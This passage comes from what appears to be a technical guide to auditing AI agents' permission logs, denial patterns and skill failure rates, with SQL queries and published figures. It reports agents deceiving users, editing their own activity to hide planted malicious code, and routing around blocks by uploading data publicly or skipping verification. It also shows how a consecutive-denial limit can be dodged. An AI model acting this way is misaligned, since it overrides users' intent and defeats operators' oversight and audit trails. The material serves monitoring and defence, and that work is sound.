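The policy engine can avoid most of these choices by keeping a local buffer. The organisation with 0.5 GB of records a day would produce about 21 MB during an hour's outage, so even a small disk could hold several days of records. The agent must not be able to reach the buffer, and no outside witness covers the buffered records until the connection returns. An operator might therefore allow payments for the first few minutes of an outage and then stop them. Once logging resumes, the policy engine should record when the outage began and ended and how many unrecorded calls it allowed, so that nobody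 mistakes the gap for a quiet period.

The policy engine should also save the decision record before the skill starts. If it saves the record afterwards, a crash in between can leave a payment without any record. The software saves the outcome record after the money has gone, so if that save fails, it can only keep trying and refuse the agent's next risky call.

### Agents that interfere with records

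METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. As of June 2026 it held 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had applied it.

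This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. It chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, and 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often agents try to hide what they have done.

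A later case, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, comes closer to tampering. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. General monitoring detected unusual network traffic, the institute declared a security incident, and the project's maintainer rejected the code. Without the separate network monitoring, someone reviewing only the edited activity might well have missed the problem.

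### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only issues refunds probably isn't high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention permission decisions or protection against editing. A log that an administrator could rewrite without detection might therefore satisfy Article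 12, though the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may require more protection.

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system (or have it developed) and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 19 gives providers a similar duty to keep logs, and *Obligations on providers*, an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also gives six months as the minimum. A company whose vendor holds all the logs may have none under its control, so it should secure access to them in the contract.

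These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. They apply to a system already in use before its date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing an agent's underlying model might count as a significant change, so an older agent may not stay exempt.

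The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26, for some products whose safety laws already give equal protection. The EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to retain all the data it needs to assess compliance, so an operator who deletes logs on a fixed schedule needs a way to pause the deletion.

The joint guidance has no legal force, but it is more specific than Article 12 about protecting logs from agents. Australia also has a standard for its own government agencies. In its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, the Digital Transformation Agency asks them to secure an agent's logs when they shut the agent down. Operators often run agents in temporary environments, and deleting one also deletes any log stored only there.

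### How long to keep the records

The six-month legal minimum is too short for some investigations. If a customer disputes a payment after seven months, an operator who keeps logs only that long has already deleted the record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs among the information investigators need to work out why an agent failed. It also argues that public reports omit useful but sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history.

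The same material makes long retention risky, because a year of customer requests is worth stealing and an employer could use the log to monitor its staff. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, and the Omnibus confirms that data protection law still applies. Under that law, an organisation generally can't keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

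Operators can keep different parts of the record for different periods. An operator might keep the decision, the rule and the keyed hash of an account for two years, but the full text of a message for only six months. This seems better than one period for everything, because investigators can still trace payments to an account after the operator has deleted the most revealing text. But keyed hashes can be personal data, so the operator needs a reason for the longer period too.

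Deleting the text mustn't break the hash chain. If a record contains the message itself, nobody can recalculate that record's hash once the message is deleted. The software can avoid this by storing the message separately with a long random number and logging only a hash of the two combined. Later, it deletes both the message and the number. The chain can still be verified, and nobody can test guesses about the message against the remaining hash without the random number.

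An operator can also delete the oldest records as a block and keep the hash of the last one deleted. In the toy chain, an operator who deletes records 1 and 2 but keeps the hash 180 can still check record 3, because 7 × 180 + 25 gives 285.

Someone also has to be able to find the records. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. An operator can test retrieval by asking a colleague to find the record of a specific refund from five months ago and verify its hash.

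## Reading approvals and denials for signs of trouble

Most denials in a working system are harmless, and a harmful action that succeeds usually appears in the log as an approval. Operators will therefore waste a lot of time if they investigate every denial, and will miss the worst cases if they treat a log without denials as good news. Running a few queries regularly is more useful, provided the operator rules out the innocent explanation for each result before treating it as a sign of trouble.

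The queries below use PostgreSQL's version of SQL. They run on a table called `decisions`, whose columns match the fields of the example refund record.

### Denial rate per skill

```sql
SELECT skill, policy_version, count(*) AS checks,
       avg(CASE WHEN decision = 'deny' THEN 1.0 ELSE 0.0 END) AS denial_rate
FROM decisions
WHERE time >= now() - interval '1 day'
  AND decided_by <> 'error_handler'
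GROUP BY skill, policy_version
ORDER BY denial_rate DESC;
```

A jump in the denial rate usually follows a changed rule or a new kind of task that the rules don't cover yet, so the query lists each policy version separately. If the refund skill's denial rate goes from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 under the same policy version, the requests have changed. A new model may be writing worse arguments, or somebody may have planted instructions in customers' messages. The `reason` codes help distinguish these causes, because a badly formatted amount and an unverified account produce different codes.

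The query leaves out refusals by an error handler because no judgement about the action was made. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code blocks an action when its automatic reviewer fails to return a usable answer, so a reviewer outage could look like a wave of attacks. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

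Small daily counts of denials can mislead because they vary by chance. Suppose a skill gets 400 checks a day and the policy engine normally refuses 0.5% of them, an average of two denials a day. Chance alone will produce five or more on about one day in 19. With 50 such skills, two or three will reach five or more on an average day. If the operator sets the alert at eight denials instead, chance will trigger it about once every 18 days across all 50.

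This arithmetic assumes that denials are independent, but retries break that assumption. An agent that attempts the same refund six times produces six denials from one problem. Counting runs with at least one denial removes most of this effect.

### A permission requested for the first time

```sql
SELECT agent_id, permission, min(time) AS first_request
FROM decisions
GROUP BY agent_id, permission
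HAVING min(time) >= now() - interval '1 day';
```

The innocent explanation for an unexpected permission check is a new task or a new version of a skill. The operator can check `skill_version` and then read the user's request in the transcript. The check is more worrying if nothing in that request called for the permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that had to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

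During an agent's first weeks almost every permission is new, so the query is useful only once the agent has some history. If the operator keeps only six months of logs, a permission that the agent last used seven months ago will also look new. The operator can avoid this by keeping a small, permanent table of first uses.

Broad permissions hide new behaviour. For example, an agent with AlexClaw's `:web_read` can contact a website for the first time without requesting a new permission. The operator can run the same query on destinations instead. OpenAI applies this idea to its own staff through a network policy that, according to *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

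### A denial followed by another route

```sql
SELECT d.run_id, d.skill AS refused, a.skill AS allowed, a.time
FROM decisions d
JOIN decisions a
  ON a.run_id = d.run_id
 AND a.arguments->>'destination' = d.arguments->>'destination'
 AND a.time > d.time
 AND a.time <= d.time + interval '10 minutes'
WHERE d.decision = 'deny' AND a.decision = 'allow';
```

This query finds runs in which the policy engine refused an action and then, within ten minutes, allowed another with the same destination. This pattern is often intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer path and not try to get around the block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

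When an agent tries something else after a denial, the operator has to judge whether the second action had the effect the rule was meant to prevent. If the policy engine stops an agent from mailing a customer list to an outside address, and the agent then mails the same address to say that the list isn't available, nothing has gone wrong. If it instead uploads the list to a file-sharing service and mails a link, the data has leaked anyway.

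Agents also try workarounds after ordinary errors. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, from Anthropic's incident log, a pre-release software check failed and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Neither sequence began with a denial, so the operator would need the records of failed calls to find them.

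The query also misses routes that don't share a destination. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks such as cancelling old jobs on a computer cluster. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file that listed the jobs. Both actions have the same effect, but their log records have almost nothing in common. For a few important resources, the operator can list every known route and have the policy engine log the same resource name for each.

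### Permissions granted but never used

This query needs a second table, `grants`, which lists what each agent may do and since when.

```sql
SELECT g.agent_id, g.permission
FROM grants g
WHERE g.granted_at < now() - interval '90 days'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM decisions d
    WHERE d.agent_id = g.agent_id
      AND d.permission = g.permission
      AND d.time >= now() - interval '90 days');
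```

Some permissions go unused for a good reason, such as being reserved for an annual report or an emergency shutdown. The rest add risk without any benefit, because an attacker who takes over the agent could use them. Removing one does little harm, since the operator will see a denial if the agent turns out to need it. More seriously, the agent may be using a permission that looks unused, through a path that skips the policy engine. The target system's own log would show this.

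The query can't find grants much wider than the agent's actual use. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. If 900 commands approved under a Python rule all ran the same two scripts, the operator can replace the rule with one for each script.

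### Approval rates near 100%

```sql
SELECT user_id, count(*) AS prompts,
       avg(CASE WHEN decision = 'allow' THEN 1.0 ELSE 0.0 END) AS approval_rate
FROM decisions
WHERE decided_by = 'person'
  AND time >= now() - interval '30 days'
GROUP BY user_id;
```

This version works when users approve the actions of their own agents. An approval rate close to 100% may mean that nearly all the requests were fine, or that the user has stopped reading them, which is usually called approval fatigue.

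Anthropic, the vendor of Claude Code, first reported that users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't establish that. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions, which is more than Claude Code's users do. The comparison with plans is also limited as evidence, because the option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", so people probably use it to ask for changes as well as to stop something harmful. The comparison does suggest that users read plans.

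*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An approval looks the same in the log whatever the reason for it, but response times can help. If the log records when each prompt appeared and when the person answered, the operator can look for long commands approved within a second.

### The study of 1,053 testers

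Measuring reviewers' attention directly requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research company, who worked on coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran.

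The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both allowed 110 commands, about one in ten.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

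There are several reasons to be cautious about the headline comparison:

- Anthropic published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default.
- The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, which also makes them easier for a classifier.
- Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

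The decline over time is harder to dismiss, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. Some of the decline could still occur because the fastest clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

In a second experiment, people were much more attentive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

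The two designs differ too much for either figure to serve as a general rate. In Yan's study, 39% of the prompts concerned an action outside the task, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Each session in Anthropic's study had one bad prompt, which was a command. Some of Yan's cases were also mild. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help.

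Unclear prompts also cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever that script contains.

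If a reviewer approves 99% of requests, the operator should probably change the prompts first. Showing fewer prompts, and explaining in each one what will change and whether it can be undone, seems likely to help more than reminding the reviewer to pay attention.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The mode skips review for most read-only actions, most file edits inside the project, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a second language model.

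According to Anthropic, the classifier works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, so it flags 8.5% of benign actions. The classifier then rechecks only the flagged actions, reasoning step by step, which reduces the share of benign actions blocked to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

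The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorized. The classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorized the agent to overwrite the project's history.

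Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which forbidden targets were close to permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

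Ji and colleagues point out that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose the hardest cases. One of their four tasks, deleting old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would still be high, at 64%. An operator whose users give vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

Newer figures cover misses but not false denials. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response.

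| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Benign actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 10,000 employee actions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
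| Apollo Research, August 2026: synthetic attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% | Not reported |

The missing numbers in the last column matter, because a classifier can miss less simply by blocking more.

A reviewer that reads only the command also can't always tell whether running it is safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Shall We Approve?* with `make clean`, which deletes either temporary build files or the source code, depending on a file in the project. They built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command. Reviewers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless twins. The six existing systems they tested allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with a different company's model as its classifier, so its result doesn't measure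 the product that people use.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges what changed. It allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. This works for local changes, which Caper can undo, but not for a payment or an email.

An operator reading an audit log has the same difficulty as these reviewers, because two approvals of the same command may have had different effects. If the record includes a hash of the script that the command started, the operator can at least see whether the script had changed.

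### How many denials are real

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, so that 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 benign ones. At its March 2026 error rates, the classifier denies 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 of the benign ones. Only 83 of the 483 denials, or 17%, are correct.

The 17% here has nothing to do with the 17% miss rate. It depends mostly on how common dangerous actions are, which nobody knows exactly:

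| Dangerous actions | Correct denials | False denials | Share of denials that are correct | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 2 |

Uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect by comparison. In the middle row, a miss rate between 9% and 30% means that 15% to 19% of denials are correct, whereas halving the false denials would raise that share to 29%.

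Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is working. But if a session contains 26 benign actions and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the chance of at least one false denial is about 10%. An operator therefore can't tell from the Gusto figure how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped, if any.

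At two minutes each, reviewing 483 denials would take 16 hours. Grouping them by rule and destination reduces the work, because one missing setting can cause dozens of denials. Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and advises users to add the destination to a list of trusted infrastructure. Before adding it, the operator should confirm that the organisation owns the destination or has a reason to use it, since an agent under an attacker's control could also keep trying to reach it.

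The 17 dangerous actions that the classifier allowed are much harder to find because they are among about 99,500 approvals. A random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain 0.17 of them on average. First-time permissions and alternative routes are better places to look.

### Runs of denials

```sql
SELECT run_id, skill, time
FROM (
  SELECT run_id, skill, time, decision,
         lag(decision, 1) OVER w AS one_before,
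         lag(decision, 2) OVER w AS two_before
  FROM decisions
  WINDOW w AS (PARTITION BY run_id ORDER BY time)
) AS recent
WHERE decision = 'deny'
  AND one_before = 'deny'
  AND two_before = 'deny';
```

This query finds three denials in a row within one run. The agent may only be repeating a reasonable action that the rules don't recognise, but it may also be persistently trying to do something its user wouldn't want.

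Claude Code acts on this signal in real time. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. According to Anthropic, users can't change either threshold.

The rule limits how often an agent can retry. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent with 3 attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent with 20 attempts has a 98% chance.

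If false denials were independent, they would almost never trigger the rule. The chance of the classifier wrongly blocking three particular benign actions in a row would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. A session would need 5,000 benign actions to produce 20 false denials on average. A run of three would then be strong evidence of real danger.

But errors on similar requests aren't independent. Suppose an agent tries to upload a file to the company's own storage, and the classifier has no information about that storage. If the classifier blocks the upload and the agent retries with a slightly different command, the classifier will probably make the same mistake, because it still lacks that information. If it wrongly blocked half of all retries, a benign action would start a run of three false denials about once in 1,000 times (0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5), more than 15,000 times as often as if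 the errors were independent. Anthropic's documentation likewise says that repeated blocks usually come from missing context. An operator should investigate every run of three but expect to resolve many of them by correcting a setting.

A rule about consecutive denials is also easy to avoid. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent that keeps making two forbidden requests followed by a harmless one never reaches three denials in a row. Codex therefore has another limit of 10 denials within the last 50 reviews, which this pattern would reach on the 14th request. A limit of 20 total denials would stop it on the 29th. OpenAI calls its rule a "rejection circuit breaker", but the rule ends the agent's current turn instead of switching off a skill, and it doesn't test for recovery.

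Handing control to a person helps only if the person examines the request. In one group in Yan's study, a model handled some actions automatically and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved 46% of those actions. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer. A prompt that follows several denials could list the earlier attempts and the rules they broke, so the person knows why it appeared.

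In an unattended run, there is no user to ask for approval. Anthropic's original description of auto mode said that Claude Code would end such a run at either limit, but the current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. An operator who wants the agent to stop can use the `PermissionDenied` hook, which passes the details of each denial to the operator's own code. That code can count the denials and end the process from outside.

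## Deciding what counts as a skill failure

Before setting up a circuit breaker, the operator has to decide which outcomes count as failures. A careless rule can make a working skill look broken. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office email, withdrew an earlier claim that all of one model's attempts to move messages in batches had failed. The reply to each attempt included a list of failed messages, and the researchers had treated the list as an error even when it was empty.

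### Which outcomes count

For each outcome, the operator can ask whether the next valid request would probably fail too. If so, pausing calls to the skill saves time and may help the service behind it recover. If the problem was limited to one request, pausing calls would block others that would have worked.

| Outcome | Count against the skill? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Yes | A sound skill rejects odd input with an error instead of crashing |
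| Timeout | Yes | The caller got no answer, and later callers will probably wait too |
| Malformed output | Yes | The output breaks the skill's own published format |
| Empty result | Usually no | A search may have found nothing |
| Rate limit | Yes | Calls will keep failing until the quota resets, so a pause helps |
| Expired credential | Yes, and alert a person | Calls will fail until someone renews it, however long the breaker waits |
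| Bad arguments from the model | No | The skill was right to reject them |
| User cancellation | No | The user stopped the call before it had an outcome |
| Permission denial | No | The policy engine made the refusal, and the skill may work perfectly |

Bad arguments are the most debatable class, partly because they are so common. *StateMirror* (2026) reports that 1,931 of 4,398 recorded coding-agent runs (43.9%) contained at least one hallucinated tool call, roughly a call based on a false assumption about the agent's environment. If such calls counted as skill failures, switching to a weaker model could trip the breakers of skills that hadn't changed. They are still worth tallying separately, because a sudden rise for one skill may mean that an update renamed one of its inputs.

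Similarly, a skill is working when it correctly reports that a requested file or other resource doesn't exist. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another agent benchmark, missing files or other resources caused 59.5% of failed file calls, while runtime errors caused 33.3%.

Empty results need more care because they can hide a refused call. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant agent whose backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. A skill should return different codes for "nothing found" and "access refused". A refusal should count as a failure if nobody intended the block, since later calls will be blocked too.

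A timeout leaves it unclear whether the action happened. A refund may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived, so the software should check with the payment service before retrying. Expired credentials and rate limits sometimes affect only one user. If each user has a separate login, an expired login should count as a failure only for that user's calls.

The software also has to preserve the original cause of an error. In another of Wu's cases, a daily digest failed with a generic server error, "HTTP 502", because a provider's free quota had run out and three programs in a row had each passed on only part of the original message. Permission denials likewise need their own error code so that their cause isn't lost.

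Wu's monitoring software once counted results marked "fail" but ignored those marked "error", so it reported that every check had passed. An outcome that fits no class should therefore count as a failure until someone reviews it.

### How one class changes the rate

Suppose an agent requests 1,000 calls to a customer-lookup skill in a day:

| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| Success | 930 |
| Crash, timeout or malformed output | 20 |
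| Rate limit | 12 |
| Bad arguments from the model | 30 |
| User cancellation or permission denial | 8 |

The cancelled and denied calls never completed, which leaves 992. The rate then depends on what the operator does with the 30 calls that had bad arguments:

| Treatment of bad arguments | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 62 / 992 | 6.3% |
| Count them as successes | 32 / 992 | 3.2% |
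| Leave them out | 32 / 962 | 3.3% |

A breaker set to open at 5% would open only under the first rule.

Leaving rejected requests out of the failure rate is safer than counting them as successes, although the results here are almost the same. Suppose instead that the service behind the skill goes down and all 20 valid calls time out, while the skill rejects 80 badly formed requests without contacting the service. If the rejections count as successes, the failure rate is 20%. If they are left out, it is 100%, which describes the outage much better.

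Published failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. The monitoring company Datadog reports in *State of AI Engineering 2026* that around 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. If failures caused by capacity limits were not counted, the rate would be about 2%.

*RecSys Factory* (2026) reports a small pilot of a system that trains recommendation models, in which 9 of 16 runs finished. Of the other seven, one stopped because its input data wasn't ready, which the paper calls a "correct signal", and another stopped because a tester never answered a request for approval. The failure rate is 44% (7 of 16) if these two runs count as failures and 36% (5 of 14) if they are left out.

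### Calls, tasks and retries

The failure rate should count failed calls, since the breaker controls calls. Failed tasks are a poor substitute because many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the skills. In *EmailBench*, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls failed, but the share of test scenarios it passed was much lower than the share of its calls that succeeded. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of call errors in successful and failed tasks, because the agents generally recovered from individual errors.

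Retries make failures harder to count. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), several agent frameworks can retry failed calls automatically, and a plugin for Google's framework does so up to three times. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, the original call and all three retries will fail only 0.16% of the time. An operator who counts only final results would therefore think the skill almost never fails.

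Every attempt should therefore count towards the breaker's rate. But retries often fail for the same reason as the original request, and Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which blind retries repeated the original error. If 1 request in 100 always crashes the skill, retrying it three times raises the measured failure rate from 1% to 3.9% (4 failures in 103 attempts). If the breaker opens after three failures in a row, that one request could open it. If the software records a call identifier and an attempt number with each outcome, the operator can calculate the failure rate per attempt and per request, and see how many different requests failed.

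The failure rate should exclude calls that an open breaker refuses. Suppose 10 of 40 calls fail, the breaker opens, and it refuses the next 200. Counting the refusals as failures would raise the rate from 25% to 87.5%, even though the skill had not run again. The operator should report refused calls separately, because users still had to do without the skill.

### When a wrong result looks like a success

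In the cases so far, the skill or the software around it has reported the failure. A silent failure produces no such report, so it counts as a success in the failure rate. In one of Wu's cases, a script saved HTTP error messages instead of the extracts from the user's notes that the next step needed. A model then turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the agent sent the analysis to the user.

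*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with results like these. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task ran once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. A faulty tool returned either an error code or plausible but wrong data, either on the first call only or on every call. An agent counted as having recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no other route existed.

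The table shows average recovery rates for nine models prompted with a warning that tools might fail. The second row is derived from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| What the tool returned | Fault on the first call only | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong data | 28% | 18% |

Recovery was on average 37 percentage points lower when there was no error code. Agents did even worse without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but only about 6% when a tool returned wrong data.

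Recovery from faults may improve only slowly as models get larger. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 points on fault-free tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models is a small sample for such a trend, and developers have since released stronger ones. ToolMaze also can't measure how common silent failures are, because Zhu and colleagues inserted the faults deliberately.

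Real services fail in this way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 handled at least one without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole unfiltered collection, which was up to 691 times too high. This failure should count against the skill, even though a misnamed filter is a bad argument, because the skill accepted the filter and reported success.

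### Checks that expose silent failures

The simplest check compares each result with an output schema, which lists the expected fields and their types. This catches a missing price or text where a number belongs, but it won't catch a negative price unless the schema also sets a minimum.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents a stricter check that learns rules from normal results, for example that a price is always positive. It caught 79.6% of the silent faults in difficult ToolMaze tasks and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results. An earlier version that used only schemas caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%. The stricter check caught only about 46% of faults modelled on Wu's incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text.

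Even the stricter check raises too many false alarms to count every flag as a failure. If 1 result in 100 is silently wrong, the check will raise about 80 correct flags and 138 false ones per 10,000 results. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran it on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of them. That rate is below the check's false-alarm rate on the simulated tasks, so we can't use it to estimate how often real tools fail silently.

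Some checks avoid this problem because they test facts that must hold for any correct service. Suppose a catalogue has 150 human samples, 60 of them from the liver. The counts for "human and liver" (60) and "human and not liver" (90) must add up to the count for "human" (150). If the service doesn't apply the liver filter, it returns 150 for each of the first two queries, which add up to 300. Dip and colleagues use this check, which requires two extra queries per filter.

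They also found that warning the agent about a failed check hardly helps. In their main tests, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with faults, and in 70.1% when a warning accompanied the suspect count. When the software withheld the count, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then said they couldn't determine it. The check suited the faults in those tests, but on new types of fault, the software alone reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

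If a skill changes something in another system, the operator can have separate code read the new state back from that system. After a refund of 40 euros, this code would fetch the refund from the payment service and compare its amount and account with the original request. This comparison also catches cases where the receiving system carries out a different action from the one requested, which *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) terms a changed call. Some systems take a few seconds to show an update, so the code should check again before it reports a failure.

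People catch many of the failures that these checks miss. In Wu's system, which had 4,286 automated software tests, a person reading the agent's output caught about 70% of the silent failures. These had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu studied only failures that had got past the automated checks, so the figure doesn't show that people catch more failures than tests do, but it does support regular review by a person. If 1% of calls are silently wrong, a random sample of 100 calls has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong call, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The reviewer needs to see the original source as well as the result, because a wrong number can look plausible on its own.

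Between reviews, it is useful to test a skill with calls whose answers are known. The operator creates a test customer with a fixed balance, and software looks up that balance every five minutes through the same route as real calls. The test should use the same filters as real requests, or it won't detect when the service ignores one. The operator should count the test results separately, because 288 easy successes a day would hide the failures of a skill that gets only 50 real calls.

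### Measured failure rates

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a deployed agent that one person ran for 23 days, 19 of them operating days. Of its 3,797 tool calls, 138 (3.6%) failed. The paper reports safety rejections and 714 language model timeouts separately from these failures. Including the timeouts would have made the failure total about six times as large.

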